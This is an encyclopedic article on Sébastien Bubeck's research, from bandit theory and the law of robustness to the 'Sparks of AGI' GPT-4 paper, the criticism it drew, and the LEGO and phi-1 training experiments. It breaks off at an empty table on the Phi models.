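# Sébastien Bubeck on "Sparks of AGI" and the capabilities of large language models

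## Career and theorems: bandits, optimization and the law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck (born 1985) is a French-American mathematician and computer scientist. Outside his field he is best known as lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level ability across intellectual tasks, in the language model GPT-4. He studied at the École normale supérieure in Cachan, earned his doctorate in Lille, was an assistant professor at Princeton and then spent ten years at Microsoft Research. The Computer History Museum's short biography lists him as vice president for AI and distinguished scientist at Microsoft. In October 2024 Microsoft announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4. Fortune reported that he had been running Microsoft's work on small language models and planned to work toward AGI at OpenAI,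 which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." He now leads OpenAI's research in mathematics.

A large language model is a neural network, a function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that engineers train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions or reason through problems. Nobody can tell from the training method alone what the finished model will be able to do, so people argue about it. Bubeck first argued from theorems, and has since drawn on hands-on probing, controlled training experiments and, lately, research mathematics.

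### Bandits and optimization

Bubeck became known for his work on the theory of decisions under uncertainty. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player faces K slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. In each of n rounds, the player picks one arm and sees only its reward. Trying a new arm may reveal a better one, but it uses a round that the player could have used on the arm that has paid best so far. The problem goes back to clinical trials, where the arms are treatments and the rounds are patients, and it now also arises when websites choose which advertisement to show.

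Regret is the total reward of the best single arm over all n rounds minus the total the player collected. The minimax regret is the regret of the best possible strategy against the worst possible rewards, including rewards that an opponent sets to mislead the player. For rewards between 0 and 1, earlier work had proved a lower bound of order √(nK) and an upper bound of order √(nK log K). In 2009 Audibert and Bubeck, in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, removed the logarithm from the upper bound, showing that the minimax regret is of order √(nK). The older strategy, Exp3, makes the probability of playing an arm grow exponentially with the arm's estimated past gains. Theirs uses a power function instead, which needs a more delicate analysis but avoids the extra factor.

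With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the change lowers the guarantee from about 480 to 316, or roughly 0.03 per round. The improvement is modest in practice, but it mattered to theorists because the upper and lower bounds now matched. The paper, by Audibert and Bubeck, won the Best Student Paper Award at the Conference on Learning Theory.

Bubeck then published two monographs. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) sets out the theory for two extreme cases: slot machines with fixed odds, and a "rigged casino" whose owner picks every payout. *Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, 2014) examines how many times an algorithm must query the value or slope of a bowl-shaped function to get within a given distance of its minimum. Convexity makes this tractable because every local minimum is also a global one. Training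 a neural network has no such guarantee, and the monograph expressly excludes non-convex problems. With various co-authors, Bubeck also worked on online problems such as k-server, in which an algorithm moves k servers to meet requests as they arrive, and chasing convex bodies, in which a point must stay inside each of a sequence of convex sets while moving as little as possible.

### Adversarial examples

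By 2018 Bubeck was working on adversarial examples, a weakness of neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. When Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn wrote *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), the best defence was less than 50% accurate on very slightly altered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Ordinary classifiers were more than 95% accurate on the unaltered images.

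They saw four possible reasons: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data suffice but the computation is infeasible, or nobody had yet found the right algorithm. Their evidence favoured infeasible computation.

They considered an algorithm that tries every candidate classifier and keeps the one with the fewest errors on perturbed training examples. If a robust classifier exists among the candidates, the number of examples the algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so even an exponentially large set requires only a moderate amount of data. But the search can take exponential time.

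To show that this time may be unavoidable, they built a task that defeats a family of faster methods called "statistical query" algorithms. These algorithms learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples, and they include stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. In the task, the two classes look like ordinary Gaussian noise except along a few hidden directions, and even there they match so many of the Gaussian's averages that an algorithm learns almost nothing from its queries. A simple linear rule separates the classes when nobody tampers with the inputs, and a number of examples polynomial in the dimension is enough to learn a robust rule. But any statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a robust rule.

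A short sequel, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), used cryptography to reach the same conclusion. Its classification problem has truly random strings of bits in one class and the output of a pseudo-random generator in the other. The generator depends on a large number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the classes apart efficiently, and a robust classifier exists that tolerates perturbations comparable in size to the inputs. Without the primes, no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing, provided a standard cryptographic assumption holds. This result covers every efficient algorithm, while the earlier theorem covered only those using statistical queries.

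Both results prove that there are artificial tasks for which robust learning is possible with the available data but computationally infeasible. They give no evidence that photographs of cats and dogs contain anything like a secret key. Human vision suggests that robust image classifiers exist, as Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn noted, but it doesn't show how much computation is needed to learn one.

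### The law of robustness

Bubeck's best-known theorem about neural networks suggests that they may also be fragile because they are too small. Solving n equations normally takes n unknowns, so a model with about n parameters should be able to pass through n data points, yet practitioners use models with far more. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that passing through the points smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely passing through them, where d is the number of coordinates in each input.

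Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant of a function f, written Lip(f), is the smallest number L such that moving the input by any distance r changes the output by at most L times r. A function with a small constant is robust because a slight change in the input cannot change the output much.

Isoperimetry is a property of the distribution that the inputs come from. It holds with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

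P(|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²)).

This means that a smooth function of a high-dimensional random input takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Suitably scaled Gaussian distributions have this property, as do uniform distributions on spheres and cubes.

The theorem concerns n independent pairs of an input x and a label y between −1 and 1, and it rests on three assumptions.

1. The functions under consideration have p real parameters, none larger than a polynomial in n and d, and a small change in the parameters makes a correspondingly small change in the function.
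2. The inputs follow a distribution with isoperimetry, or a mixture of such distributions.
3. The labels contain noise: on average, the variance σ² that remains in y once x is known is above zero.

Then, with high probability, every function in the class whose mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. An error below σ² is the mark of overfitting, because a function can reach it only by memorizing some of the noise. To do so with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded, a model needs on the order of nd parameters.

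The idea of the proof is easiest to see for a perfect fit to random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the values of a fixed function f with Lipschitz constant L cluster around one average, so the region where f equals +1 or the region where f equals −1 (or both) has probability below about exp(−d/L²). For f to fit perfectly, every point with the matching label must fall in that rare region. There are roughly n/2 such points and they are independent, so the chance of a perfect fit is about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

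A class of N functions has N chances to succeed. The union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities, caps the chance that any of them fits at

N exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²).

This is negligible unless L is at least about √(nd/log N). A neural network has continuous parameters and so represents infinitely many functions, but a fine grid over a bounded set of parameters approximates them closely. For this grid, log N is about p, up to a logarithmic factor, and substituting p for log N gives the law. For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke show that a function can get its error below the noise level only by correlating with the noise in the labels, and they bound that correlation in the same way. Their counting argument also shows that training a large network and then compressing it into a small one improves the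 trade-off for the small network by at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the large one.

For example, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 60,000 and d = 784. Up to constants and logarithms, a model with p = n parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least √784 = 28. This lower bound falls to about 9 with ten times as many parameters, to 2.8 with a hundred times as many, and to 1 at p = nd, about 47 million.

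That many parameters is also roughly sufficient. One can store all n inputs and their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump of the right height on each input. In high dimension the points lie far enough apart that the bumps do not overlap, and the resulting function fits every label with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Similar constructions on projected data match the bound for smaller p, so the law is essentially the best possible as a statement about functions in general.

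Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments, calling the comparison "highly speculative". Because real images do not fill their pixel space, they replaced 784, the number of pixels, with a guessed effective dimension of between 15 and 150, which gives a predicted minimum of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters for MNIST. In the experiments of Madry and colleagues, accuracy under attack had jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 2×10⁵ parameters and reached about 95% at around 3×10⁶. The classical rule of one parameter per equation would predict tens of thousands, so the law does better, but it still does not fit well. The predicted and observed ranges barely overlap, and since the law gives a minimum, a network that succeeds with 2×10⁵ parameters is evidence against it, or at least against the guessed dimension. The experiments also measured accuracy on perturbed test images, whereas the theorem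 relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, and they used a different measure of distance.

For ImageNet, with 1.4×10⁷ images of about 2×10⁵ pixel values each, the same reasoning gave a minimum of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Networks then being trained for robustness on ImageNet had 10⁸ to 10⁹. Bubeck and Sellke raised the "tantalizing possibility" that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist simply because nobody had built one large enough. The predicted minimum depends mostly on the data's effective dimension, which they guessed was a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count. They also cite a published estimate of about 40, which would lower the minimum to about 6×10⁸ parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached. They chose a higher figure because data packed into a small region can behave as if it had more dimensions.

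### How far the law reaches

The law sets a minimum size but does not guarantee that a network of that size will be robust. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. One kind meets the law's bound once p is around nd. The other, called random features, stays fragile however many parameters it has. The law also does not apply to a small model if its developers stop training before the error falls below the noise level.

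The limit on the size of the parameters is essential. Bubeck and Sellke built a family of three-layer networks with a single adjustable parameter that may grow as large as 2 to the power 2^d. Each whole-number value of the parameter selects a different way of labelling the regions of a sphere, so this one parameter can encode any labelling. For up to 2^d/100 random points, some member of the family fits at least three quarters of the labels with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2), where the formula would require one exponential in d. The construction relies on an activation function (the fixed nonlinear step that each neuron applies) so contrived that they could not write it down explicitly. No engineer would train such a network, but it shows that the law fails at three layers if only the number of parameters is limited, and not their size.

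Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj originally conjectured that any two-layer network with m neurons that fits n noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m), whatever the size of its weights. Such a network has about md parameters, so this is the same trade-off. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (July 2026), Shmalo proved the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for every continuous piecewise-linear activation, including the widely used ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

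A grid over the parameters doesn't work when the weights can be arbitrarily large, so Shmalo counts functions instead. A two-layer ReLU network is linear except for kinks along certain hyperplanes. At a typical point on one kink, no other kink cancels it, and the slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L there. The Lipschitz constant therefore limits the strength of every kink, however large the weights are. Shmalo can then rewrite the network and apply the old counting argument. The conjecture remains open at most widths for smooth activations, which have no kinks.

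Isoperimetry is the assumption most likely to fail on real data. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped it and obtained a lower bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded region. Their bound lacks the factor of d, so in the MNIST example the lower bound at p = n falls from 28 to 1. They conclude that a number of parameters of order n may be enough for a robust fit, and they report that models with 10⁷ to 10⁸ parameters can fit ImageNet robustly. The theorem alone doesn't establish that order n is enough, because a weaker lower bound only fails to rule out small models. The ImageNet figure is a stronger challenge to Bubeck and Sellke, because if those fits are robust in the law's sense, their forecast for ImageNet was at least a hundred times too high.

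Wu and colleagues also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for models of any size. It is restrictive only when the number of data points, n, is vastly larger than the number of dimensions, d. For n = 60,000, the bound is barely above 1 at d = 784 and about 2 at d = 15.

Peter, writing in November 2026, keeps the full √(nd/p) rate under a milder condition than isoperimetry, one that allows random values to stray further from their average. His result holds only for models of limited complexity, with at most about sixteen parameters per data point. It shows for a wider range of data that small models must be rough, but it does not cover models near p = nd, where smooth fits first become possible. He also shows that the original rate holds when the inputs form a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before.

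Bubeck and Sellke had left open how their law bears on robust generalization, meaning accuracy when someone perturbs new inputs. In *Does Order Matter*, More, Das and colleagues (2026) began to address this question by proving that a sufficiently smooth function that overfits noisy labels must do worse on perturbed test data than on perturbed training data, at least for small perturbations. Smoothness protects the memorized noise on the training points, but that noise does not help on new ones. A small Lipschitz constant alone therefore does not ensure good robust accuracy.

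Classifiers needed separate treatment because their output jumps between labels, so they have no useful Lipschitz constant. In March 2026, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, instead used the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted label changes. For a finite class of classifiers, with the logarithm of the class size replacing p, they show under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions that if a classifier fits the data below the best achievable error, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) in high dimension. A large distance therefore again requires about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance was larger for wider networks and rose with test accuracy.

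Von Berg and colleagues suggest that such results may help explain why large language models generalize, reasoning that these models have enough capacity to drive their training error to nearly zero. That premise looks doubtful. The theorems require a model to fit its training data below the noise level, but developers usually train language models on many more tokens than the model has parameters and show them most of the text only once or a few times, so the models do not fit it that closely. Even where the law applies, it concerns how sharply a fitted function must vary between nearby inputs, not whether a model can reason.

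## Hands-on tests of GPT-4: the "Sparks" paper and the dispute over it

Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft Research questioned GPT-4 at length to find out whether a language model could reason. They had access to the model while OpenAI was still developing it, and in March 2023, the month OpenAI announced it, they published the 154-page paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4*. The Computer History Museum credits the paper with driving a wide debate among scientists and in outlets such as the New York Times and Wired.

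Researchers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. In a 2023 interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck said that benchmarks no longer worked. His team did not know what text GPT-4 had been trained on, so the training data might include the questions. Google had hidden a code in its test collection BIG-bench to guard against this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck concluded that the training data included all of BIG-bench, but the evidence shows only that it included some text containing the code. He also found the existing benchmarks too easy, and poorly suited to open-ended work such as writing a film review, where a good answer may look nothing like the benchmark's stored answer.

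Tests written for people had a different problem, because they did not check for basic human abilities that GPT-4 lacked. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for programming jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and it outscored every human user of the practice site on the Amazon questions. Bubeck thought it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it, because GPT-4 would not remember today's work tomorrow, as interviewers assume a candidate will.

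The researchers made up their own tasks and followed up in conversation. They asked for a proof in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many primes, and for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The proof is in many textbooks, so only the verse was new, but few people can have written about stacking those objects. The researchers also invented software tools, described them in plain English and asked GPT-4 to solve problems with them. They chose topics to cover the abilities in a 1994 definition of intelligence: reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thinking, grasping complex ideas and learning. For some tasks they compared GPT-4's answers with those of ChatGPT, its weaker predecessor.

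"Sparks of AGI" argued that GPT-4 was a first, incomplete form of AGI. In the interview, Bubeck described general intelligence as the ability to take up any topic, reason about it, use tools and interact with people. He accepted his interviewer's description of GPT-4 as "lowercase" AGI. To be the uppercase kind, it still needed memory from one session to the next and a way to learn new concepts without retraining. He did not think general intelligence required a body, and he called universal or optimal performance irrelevant because humans have neither. He thought GPT-4's intelligence was unlike a person's, since it could solve Olympiad-level problems and then fail to add two numbers.

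His tweet announcing the paper was less careful: "time to face it, the sparks of #AGI have been ignited." Goertzel (2023), who helped popularize the term AGI, gave a fair reading of the title in *Generative AI vs. AGI*. He wrote that seeing "sparks" of AGI is a weaker claim than having built it, but still a stronger one than research papers usually make.

### The unicorn

In his best-known test, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn, which his three-year-old daughter loved, in TikZ, a language for describing pictures as code, shape by shape. Although the version he was testing handled only text, its code produced an abstract but recognizable unicorn, with a horn, a tail and legs.

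Earlier successes with puzzles and poetry had left Bubeck wondering whether the answers were somewhere on the internet. He was fairly sure that nobody had drawn a unicorn in a language for mathematical documents, and he said further experiments confirmed that GPT-4 had drawn it by itself. The result was also relevant to his earlier research, because he, like others, took adversarial examples as a sign that image classifiers had no concept of a cat. GPT-4, however, had assembled the parts that make an animal a unicorn, and he concluded that it "really understands what is a unicorn."

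That last step is the weak one, because a model that has never seen a TikZ unicorn may still have seen TikZ code for other animals, unicorns in other drawing languages and many written descriptions. Combining them is more than copying, but Bubeck gave no criterion for deciding whether it amounts to understanding. Roland likewise objected in an essay that the paper never clearly defines what the unicorn is supposed to assess.

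Drawing a unicorn has since become a traditional test for new models. In December 2025, according to Blockchain News' *Unicorn Eval 5.2 Demonstrates Advancements in AI Model Evaluation*, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman pointed to a unicorn from version 5.2, posted by Bubeck, as a mark of progress. Because the test had been famous for more than two years by then, a better unicorn may still show that a model has improved at drawing, but it's no longer evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar request.

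### The limits that Bubeck reported

Bubeck traced GPT-4's worst failures to the fact that it produces one token at a time, and so fixes the start of an answer before it has worked out the end.

His favourite demonstration gave GPT-4 a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, and asked it to change one digit so that the total changed in a specified way. Suppose the new total must be 595, which is 7 more. The answer is to change the 3 to a 4, which adds 7. Raising the 7 beside it by one adds only 3, and raising the last digit of 21 or 27 by one adds 27 or 21. A solver has to try several changes before choosing one, but GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random. Its wrong answer then became part of the text it was continuing, and it made further mistakes in justifying it.

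GPT-4 did better when the team had it write out every step of sums like this one, getting all of them right for numbers up to 40 and about 90% right for numbers up to 200. Other failures were harder to fix. Asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, GPT-4 gave the wrong gate. A second copy of the model could usually spot an invented detail in a summary if it had the original text to compare, but Bubeck knew of no remedy for questions about the world at large. When the team gave GPT-4 tools that worked backwards, it used them as if they worked normally.

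Bubeck suspected that next-token prediction might be good enough for training but too limited for producing answers, where a model needs to plan and correct its mistakes. Reasoning models have since overcome much of this limitation while still writing one token at a time. Developers train them to write out long working before the answer, so they can try a digit, check the total and try another if it is wrong.

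*The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) describes a test of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. The test is based on a psychological theory of human abilities and uses a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which can reason in this way, scored 57%. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Long mathematical proofs are better evidence that token-by-token writing does not rule out planning. Later models have proved theorems that humans didn't know how to prove. In 2023 Bubeck said that GPT-4 could not do this, and that doing it would be an unambiguous demonstration of intelligence.

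### Secrecy and the company's interest

OpenAI told almost nobody what was in GPT-4. Its researchers would not tell Fortune (2023) how large the model was, what data it was trained on or how many chips it needed. Outsiders therefore could not check whether a task was new to the model, and Bubeck based his confidence about the unicorn on his own searches and experiments.

They could not test the same model either. The team had used an early version, which OpenAI trained further before release. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 includes answers from both versions to the same prompts, and the answers often differ. Anyone could try the paper's prompts on the public model. A success would support the team, but a failure might only mean that the model had changed.

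Microsoft also had money at stake, having invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI described the investment as support for building AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Bubeck's team had early access to GPT-4 because of work on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Fortune reported in 2025 that some academics regard many company claims about AGI as a strategy to capture attention.

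Such a motive doesn't make an observation false, and the paper dwelt on failures at primary-school arithmetic, which a pure advertisement would not have done. But the team chose the tasks, judged the answers and selected the examples, so it could have favoured impressive results without intending to. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argued that the whole field was prone to this, because people readily see human qualities in objects and researchers have professional reasons to find them.

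Altmeyer and colleagues also ran a comparison that "Sparks" lacked. Other researchers had taken correlations between a language model's internal numbers and facts about the outside world as a sign of human-like intelligence. Altmeyer's team examined a range of models, some as crude as random projections, and pointed out that simple models show such correlations too, though nobody calls them intelligent. The unicorn GPT-4 drew is a different sort of evidence, since a random projection can't draw one. But the comparison with ChatGPT in "Sparks" could show only that GPT-4 was better, not that the improvement was in general intelligence.

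### The definition of intelligence

The 1994 definition that the team used came from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted and 52 researchers signed. The Wall Street Journal published it as a response to critics of *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray. The statement asserts that average IQ differs between racial groups and defends the book's suggestion that the causes may be partly genetic. Mainstream scientists now consider that genetic explanation discredited.

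The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna traced the citation in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Bender called it "astonishing" that the paper relied on such a source. Hanna suspected convenience more than conviction, with computer scientists wanting something that looked measurable and taking it from the nearest field. This is a serious criticism of the team's scholarship, but it has less bearing on the results, because the list of abilities the team borrowed doesn't mention race and the tasks were not IQ tests.

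Bender's other objection does apply to them. She had only skimmed the paper, by her own account, but said it had no construct validity, meaning evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bar exam may indicate which people will make good lawyers, but nobody had shown that it measures anything of interest about a language model. Bubeck had made much the same point about job interviews, but he thought that fresh tasks and conversation could take the place of a validated test. He said that intelligence is hard to define, but "we recognize it when we see it."

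Goertzel defends working without a sharp definition by pointing out that biologists study viruses without having one for "life". This is a good reason to keep experimenting with GPT-4, but a weaker defence of the paper's title, because without a definition nobody can say which results would have counted against it.

Bubeck's team also tested GPT-4 on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. One puzzle asked where two people, John and Mark, each thought a cat was. Bubeck said that a recent paper had put ChatGPT at about the level of a seven-year-old, and that he could not tell GPT-4 from an adult. He added that it had given him thoughtful advice after an argument with his wife, though good advice can't settle whether a model has theory of mind. Six months later Goertzel judged the theory of mind of such models "very limited". Psychologists have used puzzles like the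 one about the cat for decades, so a model may repeat the usual answer without following the story. A stricter test would change a detail so that the answer reverses, such as by making the cat's box transparent, and count the errors over many versions.

### General by whose standard?

Much of the dispute was about the word "general". The idea has a long history in psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a single number called g. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns against treating g as the cause of the pattern, since the statistics also fit other explanations. It applies the same warning to attempts to find something like g in machines.

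GPT-4's abilities are hard to place on a single scale. Solving Olympiad problems is a fair sign that a person can add, but it was not a fair sign that GPT-4 could. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the idea that minds can be arranged along one line, with narrow AI below humans and superintelligence above. If that idea is wrong, the question of how far GPT-4 had come towards AGI may have no good answer.

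François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) draws a different distinction, between having a skill and being able to acquire new ones. This is a problem for the "Sparks" argument because Bubeck treated learning as one of two missing pieces, while Chollet considers it close to the whole of intelligence. GPT-4 could use an invented tool after reading a description of it, which is a sort of learning, but this did not carry over to the next session.

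Goertzel went further and called language models narrow AI whose narrowness is hard to see. He said they can do the sorts of things that people have put on the internet, which is far more than any one person can do but still a fixed set. He also favours the hypothesis that broad intelligence differs in kind from narrow intelligence, whereas the metaphor of sparks assumes that general intelligence can begin small and grow. He acknowledged that researchers were nowhere near agreement on this.

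The dispute continues. In a survey that Fortune reported in March 2025, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a route to AGI rather than what models could already do, and the survey predates the strongest results in mathematics. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks later argued in a Nature commentary, discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that by reasonable standards generally intelligent systems already exist. Marcus answered in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who make such claims mistake high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for real-world flexibility.

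### The debate with Emily Bender

On March 25, 2025, Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, debated Bender on stage about whether chatbots understand. Bender and her co-authors had introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings words together by probability, without regard to their meaning. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarizes both arguments.

Bender argued that people understand one another by drawing on context and cues from the speaker, whereas a language model learns only from the form of words. In her view, readers supply the meaning they find in a chatbot's replies. She said that the claim that the machine understands is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, including open access to the relevant data. Without that, she argued, sensible answers show only how closely the system models its training text.

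Bubeck replied that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder." He said that benchmarks track progress, which he called remarkable, but don't show understanding. To judge understanding, he said, people have to interact with a model and probe how deep it can go. He suggested they ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand something, instead of whether the chatbot understood it. He closed by saying that language models are both parrot and spark, and that the balance is shifting.

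Neither Bender nor Bubeck trusted benchmarks to settle the question. Bender said any benchmark covers only a small part of the world, and Bubeck agreed up to a point. They disagreed mainly over who has to prove what. Bender's demand for open data is reasonable, since nobody can judge how new a task is without knowing what was in the model's training data. But her argument from form is harder to test, because it would apply to any answer, however good.

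Bubeck had also backed away from his earlier claim. In 2023 he had said, as a fact about the model, that GPT-4 really understood what a unicorn is. If understanding is in the eye of the beholder, GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn gives a sceptic no reason to change her mind. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025) argued that such debates are repetitive partly because neither side has offered a compelling definition of intelligence. It proposed scientific discovery as a better test, much as Bubeck had in 2023.

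### What hands-on probing can establish

One good answer refutes the claim that a model can never give one. This mattered in 2023 because many experts thought models could not give such answers, and Bubeck himself had doubted that components so simple could produce real intelligence.

One successful example shows little about how often the model succeeds. Suppose that each attempt at a task has the same, independent chance of success. If the model succeeds on its only attempt, that rules out only chances below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the tester makes ten attempts and shows the best, the chance could be as low as 0.5%. Readers need to know how many attempts there were and how many failed, and a gallery of examples leaves that out. One failure doesn't prove that an ability is missing, either. GPT-4 got sums wrong when it answered at once but right when it wrote out the steps.

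Probing a finished model also cannot show where its abilities came from. Bubeck hypothesized that GPT-4's training data were so vast and varied that only intelligence could make sense of them, and he thought it might take decades to find out whether this was true. Recombining pieces of its training text could also explain the unicorn GPT-4 drew. Researchers have to control what a model is trained on to tell the two explanations apart. Bubeck compared GPT-4 to a waterfall, because nobody would work out the phases of water by staring at one, and he wanted the equivalent of small experiments with pure water.

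## Training experiments: the Phi models and the case for better data

Bubeck called his programme of small, controlled experiments the "physics of AGI". In the interview for Microsoft Research, he proposed a second method from physics, building toy mathematical models and checking their predictions against real networks. In *Physics of AI*, a talk abstract, he said the mathematics need not be fully rigorous.

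Bubeck mainly wanted to explain emergence, the sudden appearance of new abilities as networks and their training data grow. In one toy model, a two-layer network learns a threshold unit, which outputs zero unless its input is large enough. His team linked the unit's appearance to instability during training, which engineers normally try to remove.

### The LEGO experiment

His example of a controlled experiment used a puzzle called LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations). *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022), which Bubeck co-wrote, gave networks chains of assignments in scrambled order, such as b = −a; d = −c; c = +b; a = +1. The network had to work out that a and d are 1 and that b and c are −1. Most chains had 12 variables. To find out whether a network had learned the general step, the team supplied answers for only the first six during training,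 then tested it on all 12.

They compared two versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. BERT has different parameters in each layer, while ALBERT uses the same layer repeatedly. Starting from random parameters, both learned the first six variables. On the seventh, BERT did only somewhat better than chance. ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth, and better than chance on the ninth. The task consists of repeating one step, which suits ALBERT's repeated layer.

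The team also tried a BERT already trained on ordinary text. It got much further along the chain, with far less training on the puzzle. Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary symbols made no difference, so the advantage did not come from familiarity with those signs. The team then examined the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Some heads linked every occurrence of the same token, and others linked neighbouring tokens. LEGO needs both, to find the other place where b occurs and to carry a value across the equals sign. When the team trained a fresh BERT on random data until its heads showed these two patterns, it gained much of the same advantage without any ordinary text.

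The experiment also exposed a shortcut. When the team supplied all 12 answers, networks that started from random parameters learned the last variable before almost all the others, perhaps by counting the minus signs, which gives the right answer without following the chain. In a variant that made the shortcut available but left out the answers for the middle of the chain, the networks did much worse on those middle variables. A test on chains like those in training would have missed the problem.

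Bubeck said in the interview that a network trained on equations and Wikipedia beats one trained on equations alone because varied data forces it to find "unifying principles" and basic components of intelligence. The paper supports a more modest explanation, that earlier training on text may give the network a better starting point.

Other researchers still use the puzzle. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) uses it to build a theory of step-by-step reasoning, and *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) uses it to study the harm shortcuts cause.

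### How the team built phi-1

Bubeck told Turing Post that after "Sparks" his team decided they had to try to build their own large language models to understand them. Developers had found that performance improves fairly predictably with more parameters and computation, and Bubeck's law of robustness linked a model's ability to fit data smoothly to its size. His colleagues Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had tried changing the data instead. In their TinyStories project, they trained a model with only 10 million parameters on simple stories written by a larger model, and it wrote coherent English.

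Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, again including Bubeck, applied the idea to Python programs in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023). They thought most code on the web taught little because it depended on missing files, did nothing interesting or came without explanation. They built their model, phi-1, in four steps.

1. They collected more than 35 million files and samples of public code and had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 for their educational value to a beginner. A simple classifier learned to predict the ratings, and the team used it to select about 6 billion tokens.
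2. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks. Left to itself, a model tends to write the same lesson again and again, so they varied the topic and the intended reader.
3. They trained a network with 1.3 billion parameters on this material, going through it about eight times. This took less than four days on eight graphics processors.
4. They fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it further, on about 880,000 short exercises with solutions, also by GPT-3.5.

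They tested phi-1 on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems that each describe a short Python function for the model to write. Phi-1 solved 50.6% on its first attempt. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, had scored 33.6%, and Google's PaLM-Coder, with 540 billion parameters, had scored 35.9%. GPT-3.5, which generated the textbooks used to train phi-1, scored 47%. WizardCoder, a 16-billion-parameter model released the same month, scored higher than phi-1 at 57.3%, as did GPT-4 at 67%.

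The more informative comparisons hold the network fixed and change the data. A network with 350 million parameters, trained on unfiltered code, levelled off at about 12% on the test. Filtering the code raised the score to about 18% with less than half as much training, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20%. Fine-tuning on the exercises then raised it to 45%. The exercises made by far the largest difference, and they had the same format as the test.

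### From phi-1 to Phi-3

The team then moved on from code to language and general reasoning.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed in training | One score |
|---|---|---|---|
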